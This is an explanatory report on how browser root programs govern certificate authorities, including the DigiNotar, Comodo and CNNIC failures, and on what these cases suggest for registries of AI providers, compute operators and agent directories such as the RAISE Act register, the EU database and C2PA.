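# Lessons from certificate authority failures for governing registries of trusted AI providers

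## How does a web browser decide which certificates to trust?

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that checks who controls a website and issues the site a certificate, a signed statement that a given cryptographic key belongs to that site. Every major browser relies on a list of CAs whose certificates it will accept. The company that makes the browser or operating system decides which CAs are on the list, and a CA that is not on it has almost nothing to sell to public websites. The CAs, the browsers, the auditors who inspect the CAs and the rules they all work under make up the Web PKI (public key infrastructure).

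The arrangement dates from September 1995, when Netscape released a version of its Navigator browser with a few CAs already loaded, including AT&T and MCI Mail. Many lawyers and security experts had expected governments to hold the top keys, and a Utah law passed that March gave the job to a state agency. Mueller's *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures* describes how commerce moved faster than legislation, because online shops needed encryption at once and browser makers had to pick some CAs to ship. Thirty years later, governments and companies are drawing up their own lists of AI providers (companies that develop a model or run one for customers) and compute operators (companies that run the data centres behind the models).

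### One visit to a bank's website

Public-key cryptography gives a website two mathematically linked keys. The site publishes one and keeps the other private, and only the holder of the private key can read what others encrypt with the public one. However, a browser that receives a public key over the internet cannot tell from the key alone whether it came from a bank's website or from an impersonator on the same café network as the user. Certificates are meant to solve this problem.

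When a customer opens the bank's address, the bank's server sends its own certificate and usually one for an intermediate, a key the CA uses for day-to-day signing. The browser then checks the chain of certificates upwards from the bank's.

1. It reads the bank's certificate, which holds the domain name, the public key, the dates of validity and the issuer's signature, and confirms that the name matches the address and that the dates are current.
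2. It takes the public key from the intermediate's certificate and uses it to check the signature on the bank's certificate. One altered character in the certificate would make this fail.
3. It checks the signature on the intermediate's certificate in the same way, with the public key of the root, the CA key at the top of the chain.
4. It looks for that root in its root store, the list of top-level CA keys that came with the browser or the operating system.

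A root certificate authority signs its own certificate, so the signature is not evidence that the authority should be trusted. The browser trusts a root because it is on the list of trusted roots.

Certificates are public, so a thief could copy the bank's. The server must therefore also prove, in the same exchange, that it holds the matching private key. Google Chrome's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) lists further checks, including whether the algorithms are sound, whether any CA in the chain is blocked, and whether the certificate appears in the public logs that make up Certificate Transparency. If a check fails, the customer may see a warning page instead of the bank's site.

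The intermediate is an extra link that protects the root. CAs keep root keys offline in a physically secure place and rarely bring them out. If an attacker steals an intermediate's key, the CA can cancel that key and use the root key to sign a new one. Most chains on the web have this shape. In measurements from 2017 and 2018 that Mueller cites, 73 per cent of valid chains had three steps and another 22 per cent had four.

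The customer learns little from these checks. TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026) analysed certificates issued in a four-week window and found that 96.4 per cent were domain-validated, meaning that the CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain name. A swindler who registers a name resembling the bank's can get a valid certificate for it, because the CA vouches only for the link between a key and a name, not for the honesty or competence of whoever holds the key.

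### Why the weakest CA sets the security of all

None of those four steps checks whether the bank chose the CA that issued the certificate. The chain can end at any root in the store. If the bank buys its certificate from one CA and an attacker obtains a certificate for the bank's name from another trusted CA, the browser will accept both. An attacker who can also redirect the customer's traffic to his own server can then read everything the customer types, and the browser will show no warning.

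APNIC's *Whose certificate is it anyway?* (2023) points out that a site owner probably wants only the few CAs it does business with or uses for free to be able to sign for its name. The system lets every trusted CA do so. In *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet*, a study of how private firms run the Web PKI, Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava trace the phrase "weakest link problem" to an earlier economic analysis of the certificate market. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) treats each root CA as a single point of failure.

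*The Size of the CA Is Not the Size of the Risk*, an episode of the industry podcast Root Causes, argues that the harm from a CA breach depends on how many browsers accept the CA, and that its number of customers hardly matters. A CA that had never issued a certificate could issue one for the wrong domain and expose a whole population's traffic to a spy agency. With most software, by contrast, a breach at the market leader does the most harm because it has the most customers. Tim Callan, who makes the argument, works for Sectigo, one of the largest CAs. His reasoning is sound, although a large CA benefits when regulators look equally hard at small ones.

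A trusted CA can sign certificates for almost any website, but the danger this creates has two limits. First, a CA that only one root program accepts endangers only the users of that program's software. Second, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.6* (2025) lets Google restrict a CA to particular domains, so a national CA might be allowed to sign only for its own country's sites.

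The number of authorities a browser trusts depends on whether one counts root certificates or the organisations that own them. *New Lists of Mozilla Root CAs* (Wilson, 2025) reported 144 roots that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, accepts for websites. Microsoft's store is the largest, with 346 roots, according to *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory*, a 2026 post on the specialist blog Unmitigated Risk. Grindal and colleagues show fewer than 250 for Microsoft in 2023, so the two counts probably use different definitions. Each root is a key, and one company can own several. When Grindal and colleagues grouped the 2023 lists by brand name, they found less than half as many organisations as roots. If that ratio still holds, Firefox users depend on about seventy organisations at most.

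Small risks add up across seventy certificate authorities. If each had, for illustration, an independent 1 per cent chance per year of issuing a certificate to an attacker, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about one half.

### Who does what

The CAs are commercial firms, cloud companies, government agencies and at least one large nonprofit. Root programs are the teams and policies that decide which CAs enter a root store, and the four most important are run by Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla. They have no formal authority over any CA. Their power comes only from control of the root store, since few websites will use a CA whose certificates set off warnings.

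Which program's list applies depends on both the browser and the device. Chrome used the operating system's list until 2022, when Google began switching it to its own. On iPhones, Apple's policies still require Chrome to use Apple's list. Firefox uses Mozilla's list, and so do many versions of Linux, as the Linux Foundation's *The View from Here* notes. The programs also differ in how much they disclose. *Certificate Root Stores* (2021), which predates Google's program, found that Microsoft published detailed entry requirements but kept the final decision to itself, and that Apple published the least.

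The lists overlap heavily but are not identical. Some of the CAs that only Microsoft accepted in 2023 belonged to governments, including those of the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Grindal and colleagues asked why the programs do not jointly run one list, and concluded that each company wants to keep control over the security trade-offs in its own product.

The root programs do share a set of minimum rules for issuing certificates, called the Baseline Requirements. These are written by the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association of CAs and software makers. Comodo, then one of the larger CAs, called the founding meeting in New York in 2005. One participant told Grindal and colleagues that the ostensible aim was to "kill" cheap domain-validated certificates, which threatened the established firms' margins. That plan failed, as the 96.4 per cent figure shows, but the meeting grew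 into a standing body, and its Baseline Requirements took effect in July 2012. In 2023 the Forum had 55 voting CAs and 11 voting browser makers. The root programs enforce the requirements, often adding their own, and outside auditors report every year on whether each CA complies.

Website owners and browser users have no vote in the Forum, but Grindal and colleagues regard the CAs as rough proxies for the owners and the browser makers as proxies for the users. Website owners pay the CAs and want certificates that are cheap and last a long time. Users are the relying parties, the people who act on the list, but they pay the CAs nothing and rarely know that the list exists. Browser makers want users to be safe, but they also want pages to load, because people who see too many warnings switch to another browser.

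### Cross-signing

Even after a root program admits a new CA, phones and computers that no longer receive updates will not have its root, so the CA faces a long wait before it is widely trusted. Cross-signing avoids this wait. A certificate is a statement about a key, so two CAs can each sign a statement about the same key. If an established CA signs the new CA's key, browsers can follow the chain from the certificates of the new CA's customers up to the established root, which they already have.

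Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates automatically, started in 2015 with a cross-signature from IdenTrust, an established CA, so browsers accepted its certificates immediately. By 2024 Let's Encrypt's own root was so widely trusted that it planned to let the cross-signature lapse. It now issues more than half of the web's certificates, while IdenTrust issues about 0.2 per cent.

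Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires a CA that is replacing an old root to have that root sign the new one before the CA applies to the program, so that copies of Chrome that cannot update will still accept the new certificates.

The drawback is that a listed CA can extend trust to organisations the root program did not select. Google therefore holds the owner of the listed root responsible for everything beneath it. Cross-signing also gives many certificates two or three separate paths to a root, so if a user deletes one root from a computer, the CA's certificates may still work through another.

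### How concentrated the market is

Let's Encrypt issued 54.5 per cent of the about 4.55 billion certificates that CAs issued in the 28 days to 19 June 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's calculations from public log data. Google issued 13.5 per cent, Sectigo 11.2 per cent and Amazon 9.2 per cent. But Let's Encrypt's certificates expire within months, so the same site counts several times a year.

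Other measures rank the CAs differently. Among websites whose CA it could identify, W3Techs (2026) put Let's Encrypt at 64.2 per cent in March. Four months earlier, W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market shares of SSL certificate authorities for websites* (2025) put GlobalSign second with 23.4 per cent, although GlobalSign does not appear by name in the issuance ranking. In June 2025, Unmitigated Risk's *WebPKI Market Analysis* ranked CAs by the certificates Firefox users encountered while browsing. Google came first, DigiCert second and Let's Encrypt third, because the busiest sites use the first two. Firefox has under 3 per cent of the browser market, so that ranking may not represent all users.

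Market share gives a fair idea of how much of the web would break if a CA vanished, but the smallest CA on the list could do about as much damage as the largest.

Google runs the root program for Chrome and is also the second-largest issuer in these rankings. This casts doubt on the claim by Grindal and colleagues that browser makers "do not participate in the CA market" and so gain nothing from unfair exclusions. Google's certificates are free, which weakens its motive to exclude competitors unfairly, but they come bundled with its paid cloud services.

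### Chrome's test for a place on the list

Google adds and removes root certificates in Chrome, the most widely used browser, "as it deems appropriate at its sole discretion" (Google Chrome, *Apply for Inclusion*, 2025). To apply, a CA files its documents in a database that the root programs share, goes through a public discussion, and waits for a decision that has no deadline. Google may refuse and "is not obligated to justify any inclusion decision".

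The Google Chrome rules also set a test. The value that each CA on the list brings to the browser's users must be greater than the risk of keeping it there. Under the 2026 policy, a CA shows value mainly by issuing certificates that sites across the internet present and that Chrome relies on when it connects. There is no formula for measuring value or risk. The test follows from the weakest-link problem. Each extra CA gives attackers another way in, even if nobody uses it, so a CA that few people need has to be very safe to be worth keeping. Google Chrome's *CABF F2F 64 Chrome Browser Update* (2025) applies this reasoning to unused roots, which issue only test certificates. From September 2027, Google will also limit each CA owner to two roots, with case-by-case exceptions.

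The test tends to favor incumbents because a large CA can point to millions of sites that depend on it, while a small CA has less to cite in its favor, even if it is careful.

### The same roles in a registry of AI providers

The table pairs each role with its nearest equivalent in a registry of AI providers. The matches are loose, starting with the first row, where a CA is listed to vouch for others, while an AI provider would be listed for its own conduct. The browser is the hardest role to match because AI customers have no common software between them and their providers. A browser checks every connection against the list in a fraction of a second and blocks those that fail, without any action by the user.

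| Role on the web | What it does | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| CA | Holds a place on the list and vouches for websites | AI provider or compute operator on the registry |
| Intermediate | Signs under a root's authority | Reseller or cloud platform that serves a listed provider's model |
| Root program | Decides who is on the list | Operator of the registry: a regulator, an industry body or a large buyer |
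| CA/Browser Forum | Writes the common minimum rules | Standards committee |
| Auditor | Examines each CA every year | Outside evaluator of models or data centres |
| Website owner | Needs a certificate that browsers accept | Business that builds its product on a listed provider's model |
| Browser user | Relies on the list, usually without knowing it | Person who uses that product |
| Browser | Checks every connection and blocks failures | **Hardest to find.** Cloud platforms, app stores and purchasing departments each cover a part |

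## What registries of AI providers and compute operators exist or are proposed?

Registries of AI companies differ mainly in what being listed does. A notification register requires providers to file information but not to get approval. An authorisation list names those allowed to do something others may not, such as buy advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. A directory helps customers or software find a provider, and may come with a trust list of the signatures that software should accept. A browser's root store is both an authorisation list and a trust list. In AI, the two have mostly developed separately. Western governments ask developers for notification and reserve authorisation for chips and data centres, while designs that resemble the Web PKI come from industry and universities.

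### Notification registers

New York State has the newest register. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the largest developers must register by that day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). DIGIT, a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, opened the registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Spangler (2026) reported the office's first full-time hire only in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

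A company must register if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The requirement covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York. The Act names no companies, but Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as expected registrants.

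A developer registers by filing a disclosure statement that lists its business names, addresses, three contacts and main owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who holds a stake of 5 per cent or more, or held one in the past five years. The threshold for a publicly traded developer is 50 per cent, so many listed companies will have no owners to report. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the facts change materially, and must pay a share of the office's costs.

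A large developer needs a current statement to operate a frontier model in the state, much as it would need a licence, but the registration section sets no safety test. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing. A year of fines would come to $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation when a large developer fails to submit a required document, and this probably covers a missing registration. A state spokesperson declined to tell reporters what action would follow if a developer failed to register.

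DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new model on their own websites. They report serious incidents to the state, and the public cannot obtain those reports under the state's freedom of information law. In mid-November the portal was behind a login and the state had not said who had registered, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Once published, the list will show customers which companies have filed, but not whether they have reported an incident.

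The European Commission maintains the EU's database, which lists AI systems rather than companies. Providers must register systems intended for uses that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, such as hiring, credit and policing. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*, public bodies that use these systems should also register, and other users may do so voluntarily. Standard Intelligence's *EU database registration* lists twelve categories of information in a provider's entry, including the provider's identity, the system's purpose and status, and instructions for use. The provider enters this information itself and, for most high-risk uses, also assesses whether its own system complies.

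Most of the database will be public, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*, a page on the Act's text. But systems for biometrics, law enforcement and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Outside scrutiny of these systems would be especially useful because people often have no choice about being subject to them.

The start date for registration is not entirely clear. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that in July 2026 the EU amended the Act and moved the main duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duty to register appears to have moved with them. But the amendment did not change the separate article that contains this duty, and a press report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act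 delays weaken critical safeguards* raised the possibility that the original August 2026 date still applied.

In the same amendment, the Commission proposed ending registration for systems that are built for a listed use but that their providers judge not to be high-risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Parliament and the member states refused, and kept the duty with a shorter form. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds that providers must still document the assessment. Keeping these entries was probably right, because without them a regulator might never learn that a provider had exempted itself.

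The Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission when a model's training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. That list is closer to a register of leading AI providers than the larger database is.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each national government keep a register of its most capable models. Developers would register a model before its public release, then confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would cover the model's size, training data, computing power, architecture, security and test results, which is far more than New York requires at registration. Developers would not need a licence or have to meet a mandatory safety standard. Those that failed to register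 would pay a percentage of their annual turnover, so larger companies would pay more, whereas New York's fine is a flat daily amount.

Under the proposal, businesses that use a frontier model would have to verify that it is on the register, and McKernon and colleagues rely on this requirement more than on fines. Customers would fill the missing role that browsers play for certificates, though they would have to check by hand. The requirement is hard to reconcile with the proposal's preference for a confidential register, since a customer must at least be able to look up whether a model is there. Some of the registries cited as precedents require much more than notification. An American food plant files little more than its name, address, products and contacts, whereas a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens faces inspections and background checks on key staff.

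China's filing procedure works more like an authorisation list. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Provincial offices review the material first. Under a 2024 technical standard, at least 90 per cent of the answers to a sample of at least 1,000 test questions must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought not to answer. The questions cover political content, discrimination, commercial violations and privacy.

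The regulator publishes the name, provider and filing number of each service that has completed the process. By the end of 2024, 302 services had done so. Apps that only call a model already on the list go through a simpler local registration, and 105 had completed it by then. Apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use. The arrangement is a little like a certificate chain, because an app's standing depends partly on a model the regulator has already examined. Users can check the number against the public list, but browsers don't check it automatically.

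### Authorisation lists for compute operators

The United States based its authorisation lists on export controls. Under the Validated End User programme, which dates from 2007, the Commerce Department approves a foreign buyer once, and exporters can then ship specified goods to it without applying for a licence each time. In September 2024 the department opened the programme to data centres, whose operators want large numbers of advanced AI chips.

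Operators that apply must describe their ownership, customers, physical and network security, and procedures for obeying export rules. They must also agree to visits by American officials. A committee drawn from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides on applications. It must vote unanimously to admit an operator, but a majority can remove one. The government publishes the approved companies, their sites and the goods they may receive, but keeps the applications confidential.

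This scheme resembles a root program more than any other government scheme for AI does, because a small group vets applicants against security criteria and publishes a list of those it accepts. But the list matters only when somebody ships chips to a data centre, so a business that later rents computing power there has no reason to consult it.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much larger scheme, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have split the data-centre list into "universal" and "national" members. Universal members, with headquarters in the United States or one of 18 allied countries, could have built data centres in most of the world after a single approval. In return, they would have had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in those countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one country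 outside the group. National members would have needed approval for each country, with a cap in each.

The scheme never operated. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. At the start of 2026 no general replacement was in force, and the Commerce Department was instead using individual licences and agreements with particular governments. In November 2025 it authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. In January 2026 it set terms for case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, including screening of the buyer's customers. Such licences can impose conditions as strict as those for a listed operator, but each covers one purchase and does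 not create a list that others can rely on.

Controls on chip shipments also leave a gap, because a developer can rent chips in another country without importing any. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud firms identify customers who rent more than a set amount of computing power, much as banks identify account holders, and report any that cause concern to the government. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a version for foreign customers. American cloud firms would have to verify the identities of those customers and their owners, make their foreign resellers do the same, and certify each year that they had done so. They would also have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. The department had not issued a final rule by the start of 2026.

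In these plans, cloud firms do something close to a CA's job, and they would have the same weakest-link problem. A developer that one firm rejects can try others until it finds one that checks less carefully, so even the most careful firm does little for overall security.

### Directories for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, often by calling other programs. To work together, agents from different companies need a way to find each other and detect impostors. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter already list the companies that host each model, but agent directories are meant for software to read without a person choosing from the list.

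*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five designs. The survey is not neutral, because some of its authors work at Cisco, which started the AGNTCY project, and several others helped design NANDA, a project based at MIT. It is still a useful guide to how much the designs vary in what they check.

| Directory | Who keeps the entries | What it checks |
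|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry, for tools and data sources that agents use | One central service | The publisher's GitHub account, and control of the domain if the entry's name is based on one |
| Agent Cards, part of the A2A protocol for communication between agents | Each agent's operator, usually at a standard address on its own website | The website's ordinary certificate |
| AGNTCY Agent Directory Service | Many connected servers | The publisher's signature, and that nobody has altered the entry |
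| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Microsoft, as a service to organisations | Compliance with the organisation's access policies |
| NANDA Index | A small central index that points to documents held elsewhere | Signatures from approved issuers |

The MCP Registry has the clearest division of labour. Anyone can read it, but publishers must sign in through GitHub, a code-sharing site, and prove control of any web domain used in an entry's name. The registry stores descriptions of tools, while the established sites that host software packages store the code and are responsible for keeping it safe. Applications periodically copy the entries and serve their users from the copy. A listing is therefore good evidence of who published a tool but almost no evidence that the tool is safe to use, which makes it roughly equivalent to a domain-validated certificate.

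Anyone with a website can publish an Agent Card, which describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The operator writes the whole card. Companies use Entra Agent ID, by contrast, to manage agents inside their own systems, and it isn't designed to inform outside customers.

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025), the paper that presents NANDA, argues that proof of identity is not enough, because a website certificate proves only control of a domain and reveals nothing about an agent's code or behaviour. The proposed central index would hold a record of at most 120 bytes for each agent, with a pointer to a longer signed document called AgentFacts. That document would list the agent's abilities, and an outside issuer would vouch for them.

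This is harder than a CA's job. A program can test control of a domain in seconds, but a claim such as "this agent gives sound medical advice" needs expert evaluation and may stop being true after the next update. To handle such changes, Raskar and colleagues propose credentials that expire in under five minutes, which they say permits revocation in less than a second. Expiry alone cannot achieve that, because a credential with four minutes left stays valid for four minutes unless the software also checks a current list of revoked credentials. Their design includes such a list, but every agent would have to consult it.

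NANDA would also let companies and governments run their own directories, and the central index would only redirect enquiries to them. This should make it easier to persuade large firms to join. The drawback, according to the paper, is that the index would hold poorer information about the agents that their owners control most tightly.

### Who would run the root?

Three of these designs borrow directly from certificates, and each leaves some part of the root program's job open.

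NANDA comes closest to the Web PKI. Its issuers could be companies, consortia or "federated certification authorities", each working in its own field and able to cross-sign one another. Software would accept only issuers on a whitelist. The paper's description of this arrangement does not specify who would compile the whitelist or what an issuer would have to show to be included. Cross-signing makes the omission more serious, because an issuer admitted under lax requirements in one field could become acceptable in another.

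AGNTCY uses Sigstore, a free service for signing software and publicly recording the signatures. Singh and colleagues concede that this still involves a partly centralised root of trust, and suggest that directories could also record signatures on a blockchain. That would make it harder to alter a record unnoticed, but would not settle which publishers to trust. They do not say whether every directory must accept the same Sigstore root.

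The A2A protocol uses website certificates instead of building a new root, so the organisations that already run root stores decide which certificates are trusted. The protocol does not specify which root store an agent should use, and an agent's list of trusted roots may come from its operating system, its programming language or its developer. Two agents could therefore disagree about whether to trust the same certificate, and neither would have a user who might notice a warning page, as a browser does.

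### The C2PA trust list

One trust list in AI does have someone in charge. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes a standard for labels known as Content Credentials. A camera, an editing program or an AI image generator can attach a label that records how it made or changed a file. The label carries a digital signature and a certificate in the same format that websites use.

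Software that reads the label checks its certificate chain as a browser does, but against the C2PA trust list. If the chain does not end at a root on that list, or at another root the software accepts, the signer is reported as untrusted even if the label is intact, because anybody could have signed it.

The coalition began admitting members to the official list in 2025 and closed an earlier, interim list to new entries at the start of 2026. CAs that want to join must accept the coalition's certificate policy. Unlike the Web PKI, the coalition also requires the maker of a camera or program to show how the product protects its signing keys and produces its labels. Only products that pass this check can get certificates from the listed CAs. The coalition publishes lists of the CAs and products it has accepted.

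C2PA's steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, all of which make products that sign content. Google has a similar double role in the Web PKI, but three other large root programs there can reach a different decision. The C2PA standard lets software makers add their own roots, so a company that was wrongly refused could still have its signatures trusted, but it would have to persuade each software maker separately.

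The C2PA list is also much weaker than a browser's list of trusted certificate authorities, because few programs reject a picture that has no label. Many websites remove the label when a user uploads a file. An AI company that isn't on the list can therefore keep publishing images that almost everyone will see without a warning.

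## How have certificate authorities failed, and who noticed?

All of these lists depend on someone noticing when a member no longer deserves to be on them. Browser makers have far more experience with this than anyone in AI, and much of that experience is public. In the worst cases, a CA lost control of its own systems, trusted a careless partner or lied about what it was doing.

### DigiNotar hid a break-in

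DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries and sold certificates to companies, lawyers and the Dutch government. Its CA servers were behind an electronically locked door, a pair of interlocked doors and a hand scanner, but its network was much easier to enter. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), the interim report of the security firm Fox-IT, found outdated software on the public web servers and no antivirus protection on the servers the firm examined. All the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to all of them, and the password was weak enough to guess by brute force.

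*Black Tulip*, Fox-IT's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), found that the intruder got into a DigiNotar web server on 17 June 2011, reached the CA servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Controlling a server was not enough to issue certificates, because DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a separate hardware device that an employee had to unlock with a smartcard and a PIN. But according to the logs, the device was automatically signing routine lists of revoked certificates, so somebody must have left keys unlocked.

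DigiNotar's staff noticed first. On 19 July they repaired an automatic daily check that had stopped working, and it found 128 certificates that did not match the company's records. DigiNotar revoked these immediately, another 129 on 21 July and 75 more on 27 July. On 28 July it learned that a computer in Iran had checked the status of a false certificate. By the end of the month the company believed it had contained the intrusion, but it had found only 332 of the 531 false certificates that Fox-IT later counted. The true number may be higher, because the intruder had deleted and altered records.

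The company did not tell the browser makers about any of this. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises it for not promptly informing its customers or the authorities.

One of the certificates that DigiNotar had missed covered every address ending in google.com. From 4 August, attackers used it on a large scale against people in Iran. They probably planted false entries in the directories that internet providers use to look up addresses, so that a request for Gmail went to the attackers' server. That server presented the false certificate, and most browsers accepted it because it chained back to a root they trusted.

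Many browsers also checked DigiNotar's status server to see whether the company had revoked the certificate. The server had no record of it and returned "good", the standard response for unknown certificates at the time. It returned that response more than 650,000 times in a month.

The requests came from 298,140 internet addresses. This is a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some old browsers never sent such requests. The interim report put the Iranian share of the addresses above 99 per cent, and the final report lowered it to 95 per cent. Most of the other addresses Fox-IT sampled belonged to proxies and anonymity services, which people in Iran may well have been using. The attackers could have read the victims' email, logged in to their other Google services and reset their passwords on sites such as Facebook.

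On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google support forum about a warning from Chrome. Chrome had a short built-in list of the CAs allowed to issue certificates for Google's own sites, a technique called pinning. DigiNotar was not on the list, so Chrome blocked its certificate even though it passed every ordinary check. Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) drew comments from Iranian readers, who were among those most at risk, complaining that they could not download or update Chrome in Iran, though it was the only browser that would have warned them. Some blamed American sanctions.

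The forum post came seven weeks after the first false certificate and almost six weeks after DigiNotar discovered the problem. Browser makers began removing DigiNotar the next day. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gave three reasons for the removal: the company had failed to notify Mozilla, nobody could tell how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Some of the false certificates were for Mozilla's own add-ons site.

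### A government that could not do without its CA

The Dutch government relied on DigiNotar's certificates for its citizen login service and for vehicle and property registration. Its computer emergency team at first assured Mozilla that the government's certificates came from a separate process that the intruder had not reached, and Mozilla exempted them from the removal. Fox-IT then found traces of the intruder, with administrator rights, on the server that issued them. The government withdrew its assurance and took over running DigiNotar, and Mozilla ended the exemption.

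Forstrom (2011) announced in *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* that Microsoft would delay an update blocking every DigiNotar certificate for a week in the Netherlands. It did so "at the explicit request of the Dutch government", which needed time to replace certificates. Dutch users who wanted the update sooner had to install it themselves. CIO reported that Piet Hein Donner, the responsible minister, argued that an immediate withdrawal would disrupt or even block automatic communication between computers.

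Dutch public services depended on DigiNotar. Most government websites nearly went offline, according to DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011), and Dutch lawyers had to file court documents on paper. Fox-IT could not shut down two of DigiNotar's systems to copy their disks because the tax and customs administration needed them running. The week's delay probably did little harm, since the known attack was on people in Iran, but it would have been much more dangerous if the attackers had targeted Dutch citizens.

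A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the Gmail user's post. Later reviews also blamed the state. The government evaluation *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* found that the criteria for supervising the company were unclear. Van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, pointed to weak oversight and the lack of a plan for limiting the damage.

### Comodo reported its reseller's breach

Comodo had suffered a similar attack in March 2011 and survived it. CAs often sell through resellers, and Comodo let some of them check applicants on its behalf. On 15 March an attacker used the account of an Italian reseller to order nine certificates for sites including Google, Yahoo, Skype and Mozilla. Comodo's system issued them because it relied on the reseller's checks.

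Comodo noticed within hours, revoked all nine certificates and told the browser makers, who prepared updates to block them. The public found out roughly a week later. By then Jacob Appelbaum, who worked on the Tor anonymity network, had spotted the blocked certificates in Chrome's published source code and worked out which CA had issued them.

Mozilla later said it had treated the two companies differently because Comodo had detected and contained the problem and reported it immediately, whereas DigiNotar's silence left Mozilla with no confidence that it would hear about the next breach. Comodo's size may also have mattered. ENISA put its market share at about a quarter and suggested that it might be too large to fail.

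Readers of Mozilla's post argued over whether Comodo had been treated too leniently. One warned that removing Comodo would teach other CAs never to publicise a mistake. Another replied that Comodo had already issued a certificate for a Mozilla domain to the wrong person and claimed to have fixed the cause. In December 2008, Eddy Nigg, the founder of a rival CA called StartCom, had bought a certificate for mozilla.com from a different Comodo reseller without anyone checking that he had a right to it. Encouraging CAs to disclose mistakes is a good reason to forgive a first lapse, but a weaker reason to forgive a second one of much the same kind.

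The same person may have attacked both Comodo and DigiNotar. Fox-IT found a script on a DigiNotar server containing a Persian phrase that had also turned up after the Comodo breach, and a hacker claimed responsibility for both attacks. SecurityWeek reported that he also boasted of still having access to Comodo resellers. If he carried out both attacks, the companies' precautions and responses explain much of the difference in outcome. Comodo revoked all nine of its false certificates within hours, whereas DigiNotar issued at least 531 and left about 200 of them valid for weeks.

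### CNNIC lent its signing power

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs China's .cn domain, was also a CA. In March 2015 it signed an intermediate certificate for MCS Holdings, a company in Cairo. MCS had agreed to issue certificates only for domains it had registered. But CNNIC did not write that limit into the intermediate certificate, so browsers would accept an MCS certificate for any site.

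MCS put the key in a firewall that inspected its employees' encrypted traffic. Such a device impersonates each website an employee visits by making a certificate for that site on the spot. Companies that do this normally create a private root and install it only on their own computers. CNNIC's signature would have made the firewall's certificates work on almost anyone's computer.

Google noticed on 20 March, about a day after the tests began. MCS said one of its engineers had been browsing with Chrome, which detected that a Google site's certificate came from the wrong CA and reported it. Google disclosed the case on 23 March and announced on 1 April that Chrome would stop trusting CNNIC's root certificates, with a temporary exception for existing customers. Mozilla stopped accepting new CNNIC certificates. CNNIC called Google's decision "unacceptable and unintelligible".

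CNNIC had given MCS the power to sign certificates and could not see what MCS did with it. Comodo's reseller could only place orders, and Comodo had a record of each one. This difference helps justify CNNIC's harsher penalty, even though there was no sign that the false certificates had left MCS's own network.

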